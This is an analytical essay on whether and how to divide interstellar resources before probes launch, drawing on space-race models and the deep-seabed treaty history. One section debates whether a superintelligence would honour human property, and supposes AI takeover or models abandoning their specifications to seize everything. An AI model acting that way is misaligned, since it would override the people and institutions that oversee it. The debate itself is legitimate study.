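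These pressures are a strong reason to doubt that governments would halt industry near Earth. They are a much weaker reason to doubt a ban on leaving the Solar System, since no company currently makes money from other stars and no army needs satellites there. The pressure would grow as probes became practical, but for now a narrow ban looks easier to negotiate than a division of the reachable universe.

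In Forethought's essay, MacAskill also thinks it likely that the world will not choose to postpone the widespread acquisition of space resources, and he expects perhaps only a few years between people realising that settlement is near and its happening. He fears a default of "seizers keepers", in which whoever grabs the resources first holds them indefinitely. A ban offers no protection against this once someone breaks it, because it contains no rule about who owns what. Governments could add a division that took effect only after a breach, but they would then have to negotiate the shares, which the ban was supposed to let them put off.

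## The case that advance claims will not count

Bans and divisions both work only if a promise made on Earth still matters once probes can fly. Some people doubt that it would, whatever its terms, because superintelligence might displace the signatories, or one power might win so completely that it had nobody left to bargain with. Others think settlers could look after themselves without any division.

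### Property after superintelligence

In his January 2026 essay "On Owning Galaxies", Simon Lermen argues against the belief that shares in companies like OpenAI will one day buy moons and galaxies. He calls property rights "entries in government databases" and argues that they hold only while someone with enough force backs them. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because the Aztecs, though rich, were too weak to stop them. A superintelligence would be stronger than any state, so no state could enforce a human title to a galaxy against it.

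Lermen thinks this is true of almost any superintelligence we might build. One that wanted the universe for itself would keep it. If it obeyed only its company's chief executive, he would be very unlikely to step down just because the board had a legal right to remove him. And if it cared about humanity's interests, it would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived. A group of AI systems might find it useful to respect each other's property, but Lermen sees no reason for them to respect ours. *Dos Capital*, an essay on the economics of advanced AI, makes a similar argument and quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea.

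Scott Alexander, whose essay was among those Lermen criticized, replied under the post. He agreed that nobody gets anything if the AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers didn't intend. But he thought there was also a strong possibility that AI would follow its specification, the document in which a company sets out how its models should behave. Such a system would serve its users, obey national law and defer to some kind of board, much as a good remote worker does. The rich people and officials around it would want to keep the existing order, and hardly anyone would have time to replace it, so property could survive.

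Alexander also doubts that a chief executive could secretly rewrite the specification in his favour. The executive would need help from the people who train and test the models, probably for months, without any of them telling the government. Another reader asked whether a whole company might act against the rest of the world, which seems less far-fetched. Lermen's main answer was that companies write these specifications for chatbots. Training a model to follow one in familiar situations may not make it follow the rules when it could take over instead. He added that under OpenAI's specification, models should not act as enforcers of the law, which fits badly with the hope that they will uphold property rights.

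In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander treats a future owned by a few oligarchs as only one scenario among many, "a tiny shoreline" between annihilation and abundance for everyone. One commenter who defended the idea of owning galaxies still thought that, if we get superintelligence, the chance that it won't care about property is above 90%. These are guesses, but even the defenders don't expect today's shareholders to own galaxies.

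A treaty between governments is somewhat more likely to count than a share certificate. In the scenario the same commenter defended, a small group controls the superintelligence and splits space among its members because that is an obvious compromise. Each member can do anything in their own region except a few things such as torture. Lermen considers this unlikely but says it isn't the view he was attacking. If the governments that signed an advance division also controlled the AI, they could tell it to carry out the agreement.

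Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, offers a reason why AI systems might respect human property even if nobody could force them to. In Filan's *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, he argues that the other 49 American states don't amend the constitution and take everything in Alaska, which he values at about a trillion dollars, because everyone else would then wonder who was next and have less reason to work or invest. Assadi wants AI systems to own property too, and expects them to reason the same way. He argues that each generation of AI will eventually become obsolete, so it would be foolish to establish that the strong may rob anyone who is no longer useful.

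Filan objected that Alaskans are much like other Americans, whereas humans in this future would produce nothing. AI systems might also be able to upgrade themselves forever, so they would never need to fear becoming obsolete. Assadi replied that people could perhaps be upgraded too. *Dos Capital* is more pessimistic, and expects AI systems that can own property to end up with all the capital even if they respect humans' property rights. AI systems might also respect one another's property while taking ours, as the powerful have often done to groups that had money but no power.

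Assadi's argument is probably stronger for a factory than for an unvisited galaxy. Seizing a factory disrupts production and frightens other owners, but cancelling an unused claim might alarm hardly anyone, unless people had already traded such claims or borrowed against them.

Even if Lermen is right, a division may still be useful. Under the earlier condition, a party waits if q·s (its promised share, discounted for mistrust) is at least r (what it could seize). Suppose that with probability t a superintelligence takes everything, including whatever an early launcher has seized. The condition becomes

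(1 − t)·q·s ≥ (1 − t)·r

and t cancels out. A takeover would make the agreement worthless, but it would make cheating worthless too, so neither party has any more reason to launch early than before.

It would be different if the superintelligence tore up paper claims but left alone anyone who already occupied a galaxy. Only the left side would then shrink:

(1 − t)·q·s ≥ r

With a promised share of 0.5, a possible grab of 0.4 and complete trust, a party would wait only if t were 0.2 or less. An advance division is therefore pointless if a takeover is practically certain, or if one is fairly likely and would spare whoever had launched early. It is still useful if there is a decent chance that AI will follow the law or obey the signatories, and if early launchers would do no better than anyone else when it doesn't. If superintelligence arrives before interstellar probes, as in *AI 2040*, no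 one will have seized any galaxies that it could spare.

### One winner before the first launch

A person or a government could also make the agreement irrelevant by taking control before anyone leaves for the stars. In "3 Stages of Competition for the Long-Term Future", Jordan Stone, who works on space governance, describes successive contests for Earth, the Solar System and the galaxy. He guesses that the contest for Earth determines about 70% of the long-term future and the contest for the Solar System 30%, with what he calls a rounding error left for the race to other stars.

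The contest for the Solar System is over sunlight. The winner would build a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, and use their power to mine asteroids for more collectors. The swarm would grow slowly at first and then very fast. In a 2013 plan by Sandberg and a colleague, which Stone uses as his starting point, 99% of the material arrives in the last four of 31 years. Stone estimates that the first collectors would multiply about 80-fold in four years, or roughly triple every year. If a company spent $500 million to start a swarm, a rival that noticed four years later would need $40 billion to catch up.

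Whoever controlled even part of a swarm could send probes across the galaxy and stop others from doing so. Without a swarm's power, a rival would struggle to reach the nearest star in much less than a century. It might push its craft with a laser, but the swarm's owner could block the beam, and a craft that needed a laser to slow down would then overshoot its destination. Stone says that space governance matters much less if a small group takes over the world and doesn't care what anyone else thinks. Such a group would presumably ignore an advance division of the galaxies.

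Stone's readers disagreed about how likely this is. One thought Earth's economy had so much room to grow that somebody could win before going into space. Another argued that no group with the technology would wait a year, because the delay would be disastrous, so several would start growing together. A third compared today's space industry to a medieval blacksmith who hopes to build a gigafactory, and doubted that anyone could keep so large a programme secret. Stone gives only a 20% chance that a swarm could pass for an asteroid mine, and then not for long. He also acknowledges that he may be in a minority in dismissing the race to other stars, which MacAskill and Moorhouse take seriously.

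Stone's percentages are about when people will make the decisive choices, not the odds of a dictatorship, and one of those choices could be a treaty between the great powers. *Carving up the future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the groups in power may negotiate over the long-term future well before anyone launches a probe, as Spain and Portugal divided the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return. The negotiation could happen through an international convention on AI or a secret deal between AI companies and the American government. If the future will be settled this early, the powers should negotiate a division while more than one of them still has something to bargain with.

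A leader who isn't sure of winning has a reason to sign. With the square-root values used earlier, a power should prefer a guaranteed half to a 0.7 chance of getting everything. But the half is guaranteed only if the agreement binds whoever wins. A government that controlled the Sun could break a promise about distant galaxies with few consequences, and later rulers could reverse any sale of them. The agreement would therefore have to prevent anyone from becoming that dominant.

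Inspectors could count solar collectors, for example, and enforce a limit on each country's share of the Sun's output. Forethought has suggested acting even earlier, through a multilateral project to develop advanced AI or a larger role for democracies other than the United States in making AI chips. It warns that such measures could also worsen an arms race. Any of these measures would be harder to agree on than a division of the galaxies, because governments would have to give up something they want now.

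An early agreement might also have some influence on a winner. When a sceptic said he expected advanced AI to remake space governance anyway, Stone replied that governments using AI will inherit whatever institutions exist when it arrives. He adds in his essay that a plan for the universe could be very valuable if whoever took over the world was willing to listen to advice. Someone who had just taken over the world seems unlikely to be willing.

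A division is useless if one side is bound to win whatever anyone signs and will then ignore its promises. It is most useful if several powers are nearly level, none is confident of winning, and the agreement helps to keep them level. A power that expected to lose would be the hardest to satisfy. It might launch early out of desperation, because probes already on their way could be the only thing the winner couldn't take.

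### Settlers without a treaty

Some people would be happy to see colonists leave without first dividing up space. Forethought calls this "galactic anarchy" and says its appeal is an explosion of diversity, with all sorts of people setting up their own societies. If holding a star system takes far fewer resources than conquering it, the people in each system could govern themselves without much fear of their neighbours.

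*Celestial Anarchy*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, an American research institute, makes an economic case for property rights in space without states. It interprets the Outer Space Treaty as preventing governments from extending their territory to celestial bodies or supporting their citizens' property rights there. But it argues that privately enforced property rights could emerge in space, as they have in places on Earth without a government.

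A commenter on Lermen's essay pointed to a model by the biologist John Maynard Smith that shows how this could happen. Two animals that meet over territory can each fight for it or back down. Suppose the one that got there first fights if challenged, and the one that came second leaves. If the territory is worth 10 and each animal is first half the time, each gets 5 on average and neither is hurt.

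An animal that always fights gets 10 unopposed when it is first. When it is second, it has to fight, and we can assume it wins half the time. If losing a fight is worth −30, each fight is worth −10 on average. The animal's overall average is then 0, which is worse than the 5 it would get by following the rule. If losing is worth only −4, each fight is worth 3 on average and the overall average is 6.5, so the animal does better by ignoring the rule. In this model, property can survive without police as long as the harm from losing a fight is greater than the value of the territory. Defence dominance would help by increasing attackers' losses.

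But the rule that keeps the peace also rewards whoever arrives first. Suppose two groups could each settle 50 of 100 empty star systems if they launched together, but a year's head start would get one of them 80. If settled systems are easy to defend, the group that left first keeps its extra 30 for good, so it would be willing to use up to 30 systems' worth of resources to get that head start. If the systems were easy to conquer, being first would be worth less. The security that lets settlers govern themselves therefore makes the race for unoccupied systems worse. Forethought accepts that defence dominance could bring peace, but still expects a free-for-all to encourage this kind of racing.

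Under an advance division, settlers would back down for whoever the treaty named instead of whoever arrived first. In the simple model this works just as well, because all that matters is that both sides can tell who is supposed to leave. In space it would be harder, since whoever arrived first might have spent a thousand years building defences, and the rightful owner would have to attack. A division that relied on settlers to enforce it could fail because the defender's advantage, which makes self-government work, would favour whoever arrived first.

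Dividing the systems in advance would be useful if settlers wanted the same ones and early arrivals could keep them, but unnecessary if there were more empty systems than anyone wanted or if launching earlier hardly changed who got them. Even where a division was useful, it might be needed only until every system had an owner. Forethought suggests that its nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once every reachable system was settled, ideally after the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another.

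## Does launching first pay?

If the first group to reach a star gets to keep it, every group has a reason to arrive first. But launching first doesn't guarantee arriving first, because a faster probe that leaves later can overtake a slower one, and a journey of a billion light-years gives it plenty of time to do so. In *Space races*, Sandberg works out when this would happen in a race between two groups from the same solar system.

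He assumes that both groups are technologically mature, meaning that they can carry out and automate any process we observe in nature. This includes converting mass entirely into energy, aiming accurately at distant galaxies, and building more probes from whatever they find there. He also treats claimed resources as safe from invasion, because an owner could destroy them before an invader benefited.

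### Fast probes or many probes

Suppose a group has resources of total mass R. It turns a fraction f of them into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them. The energy needed depends on the Lorentz factor, written γ, which is 1 for an object at rest and grows without limit as its speed approaches the speed of light, c. The probes have a combined mass of f·R, so launching them takes (γ − 1)·f·R·c². The remaining resources supply (1 − f)·R·c². Setting these equal gives

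γ = 1/f

and therefore a speed of

v = c√(1 − f²)

| Fraction of resources made into probes | Lorentz factor | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.44c |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.87c |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.97c |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.995c |

A group that moves from the second row to the last gives up four-fifths of its probes for about 15% more speed.

The need to stop further increases the resources required for higher speeds. With a perfect engine, a probe that has to brake from 0.87c must leave home with 3.7 times the mass of its payload, and one that has to brake from 0.995c must leave with 19.9 times. Once we include the launch energy, each kilogram of payload uses about 7.5 kilograms of resources at the lower speed and 199 at the higher one, so going 15% faster takes about 27 times the resources.

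### The richer side wins

Sandberg finds that if each side knows what the other is doing, the side with more resources gets everything. It sends probes of the same mass as its rival's to the same destinations and uses its surplus to make them faster.

Suppose A has 60 units of resources and B has 40, and each turns 20 units into probes and uses the rest to accelerate them. A's probes reach a Lorentz factor of 3, or 0.94c, while B's reach a factor of 2, or 0.87c. A arrives at a star 1,000 light-years away 94 years before B. If the split were 51 to 49, A would still reach a galaxy a million light-years away more than 8,000 years before B.

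B could respond by sending fewer but faster probes. If it turns only 10 units into probes, they have a Lorentz factor of 4 and beat A's to half of the targets. But if A finds out which half, it can send probes to those targets at a factor of 4.1 and to the others at 1.9, and still arrive first everywhere. B's plan works only if A doesn't know which targets B has chosen, which is why Sandberg expects secrecy and randomised strategies to be important.

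This complicates the earlier case for mutual inspection. In Sandberg's model, the weaker side would learn from inspections that it would win nothing. It might then accept almost any offer, so the stronger side would have little reason to make a generous one.

### How long a head start lasts

Suppose one side launches at speed v₁ and its rival launches d years later at a higher speed v₂. If we measure speeds as fractions of the speed of light, the rival arrives first at a destination L light-years away when

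L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

For probes at 0.99c and 0.999c, the part in brackets is about 0.0091. Over a billion light-years, the faster probe wins even if it leaves about 9 million years later. Over 10 light-years, it has to leave within about 33 days. (These figures ignore the expansion of the universe.)

We can rearrange the formula to find how far out a head start protects whoever launched first. For the table, we assume that the rival's probes travel at 0.999c.

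| Head start | Early probe at 0.5c | Early probe at 0.9c | Early probe at 0.99c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 light-year | 9 light-years | 110 light-years |
| 10 years | 10 light-years | 91 light-years | 1,100 light-years |
| 100 years | 100 light-years | 910 light-years | 11,000 light-years |

Beyond these distances the rival arrives first, so a head start matters a lot for near stars and much less for far galaxies.

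Launching first gains very little anywhere if the early probes are crude. A ten-year lead at half the speed of light secures a handful of stars. The astronomer Graeme Smith reaches a similar conclusion with two simple models of a long-running launch programme, one with launch speeds that rise steadily and one with speeds that rise exponentially. In both, the first probe to reach a destination is unlikely to be one of the earliest to leave.

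Sandberg uses a density of 0.004 solar systems per cubic light-year, which would put roughly 20 million systems within 1,100 light-years. (The true number is probably lower, because stars thin out above and below the disc of the Milky Way.) That would be an enormous prize for anyone who wants a comfortable life for themselves and their descendants, but it's less than one part in 40 trillion of the stars in the reachable universe, even on Ord's lowest count. If we count only these stars, the share that a party could seize by launching early, r in the earlier condition for waiting, is close to zero.

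A party that wants as much as possible should usually keep improving its engines before launching. Over a billion light-years, a year's wait is worthwhile if it makes the probes about one part in a billion faster. Sandberg suggests that rational competitors might all wait until their technology is mature, and that the richer side would then win.

The weaker side can anticipate this, so Sandberg thinks it may want to launch early and in secret. How much it gains depends on how long the secret lasts. With probes travelling at 0.99c, it would secure the stars within 110 light-years if its rival responded after a year, and those within 11,000 light-years if nobody responded for a century.

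### Near stars as a way to reach far ones

The near stars also supply energy for longer journeys, so a head start could indirectly affect the race for the far galaxies. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of the solar system's resources sends its probes directly to a target 200 light-years away. They travel at 0.83c and arrive in 240 years. The other group's probes can reach only 0.55c and would take 361 years to get there directly. But if that group first settles nearby systems and then puts everything it has gathered into a single fast trip, it can arrive in 214 years.

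In this example, the second group wins only if it gathers resources for between 7 and 40 years. With less time it wouldn't gain enough speed, and with more the first group would be too far ahead. Sandberg and a colleague had earlier estimated that captured resources take 40 years to put to use. If we add that delay, the second group arrives after 254 years and loses. Over a million light-years, though, a 40-year delay would hardly matter.

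Sandberg calls the first group's direct flight a major strategic mistake, since the group could have claimed the same nearby systems itself. That's true if the group knows about the race, but a rival's secret launch could take that option away.

Suppose B launches at 0.99c and A responds ten years later at 0.999c. B reaches every star within 1,100 light-years first. One of its probes lands 10 light-years away and needs 40 years to build an industry there, so a second wave leaves about 50 years after B's first launch. If the captured resources let that wave travel at 0.9999c, it overtakes A's probes about 44,000 light-years out and reaches almost every other galaxy before them.

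A might prevent this by seizing some of B's new systems, but Sandberg's model assumes that can't happen. A might also find ways to make its own probes faster with what it has left at home. Still, the example shows why we can't assume that r is tiny just because the near stars are a tiny fraction of the total. If captured stars can be used within decades and more energy still makes probes faster, a short lead near home could gain the leader a great many galaxies.

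Stopping along the way would also extend a probe's range, as Ord suggested. Sandberg reports that a probe launched at half the speed of light and never refuelled could reach about 4 billion light-years, while one that stopped to accelerate again every billion years could reach 7.5 billion, giving it access to more than six times the volume. The benefit is smaller for probes that already travel very close to the speed of light.

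A party can also permanently outrun a rival by settling galaxies that the rival can no longer reach. Even a slower party could do this with a large enough head start. But galaxies move out of reach so slowly that a head start of a few years would secure very few of them this way.

### When nobody can fly any faster

The argument so far has assumed that a late starter can launch faster probes. Sandberg describes how dust and gas between the stars might limit their speed. At these speeds, hitting a grain of dust causes an explosion, and the thin gas hits the probe like a beam of high-energy protons. Heavier probes can survive bigger grains, but the gas also heats them. He estimates that a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at a Lorentz factor of about 12, while a thin rod one metre long, flying end-on, could go up to 96.

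Once both sides reach the same speed limit, extra resources no longer help the richer side arrive first. The bracketed term in the overtaking formula is then zero, so a late starter cannot catch up at any distance. A head start is therefore as useful for reaching a galaxy a billion light-years away as for reaching the nearest star.

I doubt the change would be quite so abrupt. The cube and the rod in Sandberg's example have different speed limits, and over a billion light-years the rod would arrive about 3.3 million years sooner. A year is only a billionth of the journey, so a one-year lead would decide who arrived first only if the two sides used almost identical designs and lost almost the same amount of time to course corrections and stops.

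For far galaxies, a common speed limit probably makes the outcome mostly a matter of luck. Sandberg says launching might become a gamble that one's own probe gets through and the rival's doesn't, which could tempt groups to launch probes that will probably fail. He compares such probes to lottery tickets. Each side could improve its odds by sending more, with no obvious point at which to stop.

### How much a race would burn

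The other reason for an agreement is to stop the racers from destroying much of what they are racing for. Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) gives the classic argument that they would. He models settlers who travel from star to star, build up resources at each one and then send out more probes. Nobody enforces property rights in empty systems, so whoever reaches one first gets it. He also assumes that settlers' values vary, and that the process goes on long enough for the fastest to take over the frontier.

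If the probes from each frontier colony start two new colonies on average, a colony could launch a little sooner with fewer probes, or send them farther at greater risk, and still replace itself. Lineages that did this would pull ahead, and their descendants would make up the new frontier. This would continue until, on average, only one of each colony's probes survived to settle another star, however many it launched.

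Settlers at the frontier therefore come to value whatever keeps them there. If those who fall behind keep the same values, they chase the frontier instead of building lasting civilisations. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

In Hanson's model, under fairly plausible assumptions about losses in flight, settlers do better to stay home and grow until growth starts to slow. He infers that settlers whose values suited the frontier wouldn't leave our solar system in earnest until economic growth here had passed its peak.

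The title suggests that most of the universe would burn, but the paper doesn't estimate the fraction lost. It also leaves out agreements between colonies. Hanson (2008) says in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that how our descendants treat their environment will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Dividing the universe in advance would be one way to coordinate.

In the forum thread *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, says his best guess is that parties who raced without negotiating would waste only a small fraction of the resources. He reasons that a very small fraction would already be enough to launch an absurd number of probes at close to the maximum speed, so using more wouldn't help. He says he isn't very confident and hasn't looked into it seriously.

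Sandberg's figures support his claim about the energy needed for speed. A solar system's worth of mass could send more than 5 million kilograms of probes to every star in the reachable universe at about 96% of the speed of light. Even an absurdly high Lorentz factor of 100 million would need only about 100 million times the energy of a factor of 2. If a launch at a factor of 2 used up a solar system, a launch at 100 million would use up about 100 million of them, out of roughly 10²² stars.

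The cost of numbers is harder to dismiss. Wei Dai, who started the thread, replied that a party might gain by sending more ships, including warships, even if speed had stopped paying. He gave a toy model in which two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each wins a share of the second galaxy in proportion to what it spends, so a player who spends a, against a rival who spends b, ends up with

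(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b)

Each player does best to keep spending until one more unit spent wins back exactly one unit. When both do this, each spends 0.25 galaxies. Together they use up half a galaxy, or a quarter of everything there was at the start, competing for one galaxy.

But this result depends on how much the players own when they start. If they had one solar system between them and were competing for 20 billion galaxies, by the same reasoning they would use up everything they had, but that would still be only one solar system. They would waste a quarter of the universe only if they repeated the contest at every stage, using up much of each galaxy they won to fight for the next.

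The waste depends heavily on how many stops settlers make. In Hanson's model, they make a long series of short hops and compete anew at each one. In Sandberg's earlier scheme, they fly directly to every reachable galaxy, which leaves few generations in which wasteful habits could evolve. Nobody knows whether direct flights over billions of light-years would be reliable enough, or whether settlers who made more stops would beat those who flew direct.

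Forethought's August 2026 piece on nightwatchmen raises a more practical doubt about whether anyone could quickly harvest most of a star's energy. The Sun should shine for about another 5 billion years. A racer that captured all of its light for a thousand years would use only one part in 5 million of what remains, and by then the frontier would have moved farther out. Using up most of a star's energy quickly requires something like the perfect conversion of mass to energy that Sandberg assumes, and no one knows how to do that.

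I think the case for huge losses from launches alone is weak, though nobody has ruled them out. A larger loss may come afterwards if settlers burn their stars early because they fear losing them, even if the probes themselves used few resources. Sandberg points to earlier work on how much more computing a civilisation could do with the same energy if it waited for the universe to cool, and says that using resources too early could lose a factor of 10³⁰. An agreement that limited only launches wouldn't prevent this.

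### Whom a division would have to satisfy, and where

The weaker side is more likely to launch early, and it could take the near stars most easily. A division would have to give it a share of those stars that it preferred to the results of a secret launch. If it mainly wants a safe home for its own people, a few million systems within 1,000 light-years might be plenty. If it wants as many galaxies as possible, it will also consider what it could do with those systems later, so the offer may have to include much of the far region.

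The stronger side matters more for the far galaxies. If it is certain to win an open race, agreeing to share them saves it only the resources it would have used in the race, which could be very little on Sandberg's figures. Diminishing returns gave a reason to share in the earlier examples, but they don't here, because a certain win isn't a gamble. To have a reason to share, the stronger side would have to worry about a secret launch, a reversal in who was richer, or a speed limit that made its extra resources useless.

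A common speed limit would make launching first more tempting, but it would also make a bargain easier. If who gets the far galaxies is nearly random, both sides can gain by accepting a guaranteed share instead. They would need to agree before either had launched, and the agreement would have to cover every distance at which the outcome was nearly random.

The Sun is a special case because it's where the richer side gets its initial resources. If the side with more mass and energy wins, a division that covered other stars but not the Solar System would leave both sides racing to build solar collectors there, a race that Stone thinks will settle much of the future.

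Dividing the stars also creates borders, where pressure to expand might continue. Wei Dai suggested in 1998 that only the edges of each region would face that pressure. Hanson replied in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) that he doubted the interiors would stay untouched for very long, but that someone would have to work out a model. An agreement would have to make a neighbour's territory not worth entering, or the parties might use up their own galaxies preparing to defend them.

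Most governments have no chance of launching probes before the leading powers do, so preventing a launch race doesn't require giving them a share. Their claim to one has to rest on fairness, or on what they could offer the leading powers, such as telescopes that might detect a secret launch before it gained much of a head start.

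## The deep seabed: a regime written before mining was possible

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned that the countries with the best technology would take the deep seabed for themselves, and proposed treating it instead as the common heritage of mankind. In the 1970s, governments negotiated over the seabed's polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese that lie four to six kilometres down. Several Western companies hoped to mine the nodules before long, but almost none of the governments could reach them. The many countries with no prospect of doing so still demanded a share.

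His proposal became the basis of Part XI of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially, so Part XI is the closest thing we have to a trial of dividing a resource in advance, with more than forty years of results.

### What the 1982 convention set up

Part XI applies to the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, known as the Area. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), no state may claim sovereignty over any part of it. Countries must share the financial benefits of mining equitably, with particular attention to the needs of developing states. The Moon Agreement of 1979 has a similar clause. The International Seabed Authority, in Jamaica, controls all mining in the Area on humankind's behalf, and every country that joins the convention automatically becomes a member.

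Nobody can buy a piece of the seabed, but a contractor can get the exclusive right to explore or mine a site for a fixed period. Under the convention's third annex, the contractor owns the minerals only once it has recovered them. A similar rule for space would let a party own the energy it had collected but not the star. Contractors also have to hand back part of some sites as they explore. In July 2026, the Authority's Council noted that South Korea had given up a third of one area and a German agency three-quarters of another.

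### One cuts, the other chooses

The negotiators disagreed about who should mine. Industrial countries wanted access for their companies, while many developing countries wanted the Authority to do all the mining itself. As a compromise, companies would work alongside an international mining business called the Enterprise, which would belong to the Authority. To make sure that the Enterprise had somewhere to mine, the negotiators wrote the reserved-area rule into Article 8 of the third annex. It works like this:

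1. A company or state agency, with a member state as its sponsor, finds an area large enough for two mines.
2. It draws a line that divides the area into two sites of equal estimated commercial value, and gives the Authority all its data on both.
3. The Authority has 45 days to choose which site to keep. It can take another 45 if it wants an independent expert to check that the data are complete.
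4. The applicant gets a contract for the other site. The Authority's site becomes a reserved area, which only the Enterprise and developing countries may use.

An applicant divides its find into two sites and the Authority chooses one, much as parents share out cake by having one child cut and the other choose. Suppose the applicant finds 200 million tonnes of nodules. If it splits them into sites of 120 million and 80 million tonnes, the Authority will take the larger one, so the applicant does best by making the sites equal.

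The applicant knows more about the sites than the Authority does, but it can't gain simply by hiding how they differ. If it conceals that one site holds 120 million tonnes and the other 80 million, and the Authority picks at random, the applicant gets 100 million on average, the same as it would get by dividing the area equally. To get more, it has to make the poorer site look richer, which is why the data have to be complete.

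Cutting and choosing could work well for galaxies because all sides can see them through telescopes and wouldn't have to agree on how many distant galaxies are worth one nearby. The rule can also take advantage of different preferences. If A knew that B preferred distant galaxies, as in the earlier example, A could draw the line between the near and far regions and let B take the far one.

When tastes are the same, though, the result is an equal split, and a stronger party may refuse to play.

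The reserved-area rule also leaves a reward for going first. Applicants choose where to look, so an early applicant gets half of the best area it can find, while a later one gets half of a worse area. An agreement that assigned every galaxy in advance would go further than the seabed regime ever has.

### The industrial countries stay out

Most objections to Part XI concerned other terms. Companies would have to sell their mining technology to the Enterprise if it couldn't buy any on the open market. A ceiling on production would protect countries that mined the same metals on land. Member states would pay for the Enterprise's first mine, and three-quarters of them could eventually change the system, even for those that voted against the change.

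In January 1982, President Reagan listed the changes the United States wanted in the draft convention, including guaranteed access for companies, more influence over decisions, no forced transfer of technology, and no amendments without American approval. The conference made some concessions but kept most of the terms he opposed. It adopted the convention that April by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and Britain and West Germany abstained.

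The US Congress had already passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act (1980), which lets the government license American citizens and companies to mine beyond national jurisdiction. The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes the act as an interim framework for use while the UN talks continued. West Germany, Britain, France, Japan, Italy and the Soviet Union passed their own laws over the next few years. In 1984 eight Western countries agreed not to license mining on sites that another member of the group had already licensed. A few capable countries had therefore begun to divide the best sites among themselves, outside the treaty.

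The UN conference tried to keep early investors within the treaty. It offered the status of "pioneer investor" to states and companies that had spent at least $30 million on seabed mining, in most cases before 1983. Each pioneer investor would have the exclusive right to explore up to 150,000 square kilometres, and priority over most other applicants when mining began. In return, each had to propose two sites of equal value and give one up. India, France, Japan and the Soviet Union registered in 1987.

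This was a sensible way to win over the front-runners, and it kept several of them in the system. It also rewarded them for starting before the rules were settled. If people expected a similar deal for space, they would have a reason to build probes quickly to qualify, even if they intended to keep the eventual agreement.

### The 1994 rewrite

By November 1993, 60 countries had ratified the convention, enough for it to take effect a year later. Hardly any were industrial countries, so the Authority was about to open with little money and few members able to mine anything.

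Governments negotiated a second treaty to fix this. In its preamble, on the Latvian legal website Likumi.lv, they cite "political and economic changes, including market-oriented approaches". The Soviet Union had collapsed, and central planning had lost much of its appeal. Concessions were also easier because commercial mining had moved further off, so no one was giving up money they expected soon. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the agreement in July 1994, hoping that every country would join. According to *United Nations* (1994), a reprint of the text with a note on the vote, 121 countries voted in favour and none against, with 7 abstentions.

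The new agreement's official purpose was to implement Part XI, but it replaced many of the terms that industrial countries disliked. Its sections on technology and production are in the Centre for International Law's *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI of the UNCLOS* (2015).

| Subject | 1982 terms | Terms since 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Contractors may have to sell it to the Enterprise | States promise only to promote cooperation |
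| Production | A ceiling protects mines on land | Commercial principles and international trade rules apply |
| The Enterprise | Member states pay for its first mine | No duty to pay; it starts with joint ventures |
| Fees | $1 million a year from the start of a contract | No such fee before commercial production |
| Changing the system | Three-quarters of members can eventually bind the rest | That power is gone |
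| Council votes | Special majorities of the whole Council | Groups such as the main consumers or investors can also block a decision |

The common heritage principle, the ban on national claims, the Authority, the special court for seabed disputes and the reserved areas all survived. But the reserved areas became less secure. If the Enterprise leaves one unused for 15 years, the company that gave it up can apply to mine it, provided it offers the Enterprise a partnership.

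The governments kept the principle that the seabed belongs to everyone but dropped most of the terms that would have burdened the strongest countries. That should worry people who hope to give every country a generous share of the galaxies. The strong countries got these terms changed before any mining had started, by declining to join until the others agreed.

The rewrite brought most of them in. Germany, Japan, France, Britain and Russia joined within a few years. The United States got most of what Reagan had asked for and signed the new agreement, but has never joined. Its constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and 34 of the 100 senators announced in 2012 that they opposed this one, exactly enough to block it.

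The other countries have kept a place for the United States ever since. When the Authority's members elected a new Council in July 2026, Italy took one of the seats for major consumers on the understanding that it would give up the seat if the United States joined.

### Nauru starts a clock

The 1994 agreement also includes a provision to stop members from delaying forever. A country whose contractor wants to mine can ask the Council to finish the necessary rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must consider an application without them. Lawyers disagree about whether it must also provisionally approve the application.

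In 2021 the Pacific island state of Nauru became the first country to use this rule. It acted for Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. NORI and a sister company sponsored by Tonga both had sites in reserved areas, which other applicants had given up for the Enterprise or developing countries to use. Nauru and Tonga can expect some income from any mining there, but a foreign company would run it.

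The two years ended in July 2023 without a mining code. TRT World's *UN to accept applications from firms that want to mine ocean's floor* reported that companies could apply from 9 July, while the Council was still debating whether it could delay approving an application. The Council then aimed to finish the code in 2025 but did not. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reported that the Council again failed to finish the code in July 2026.

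The delay stems partly from substantive disagreements. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that 46 countries now want a moratorium or a precautionary pause, largely because scientists know so little about life on the deep seabed. Members also disagree about how to share the income and how to compensate countries that mine on land. One delegate worried that there might be very little to share. Many contractors have spent much less on exploration than they had planned and blame the missing rules.

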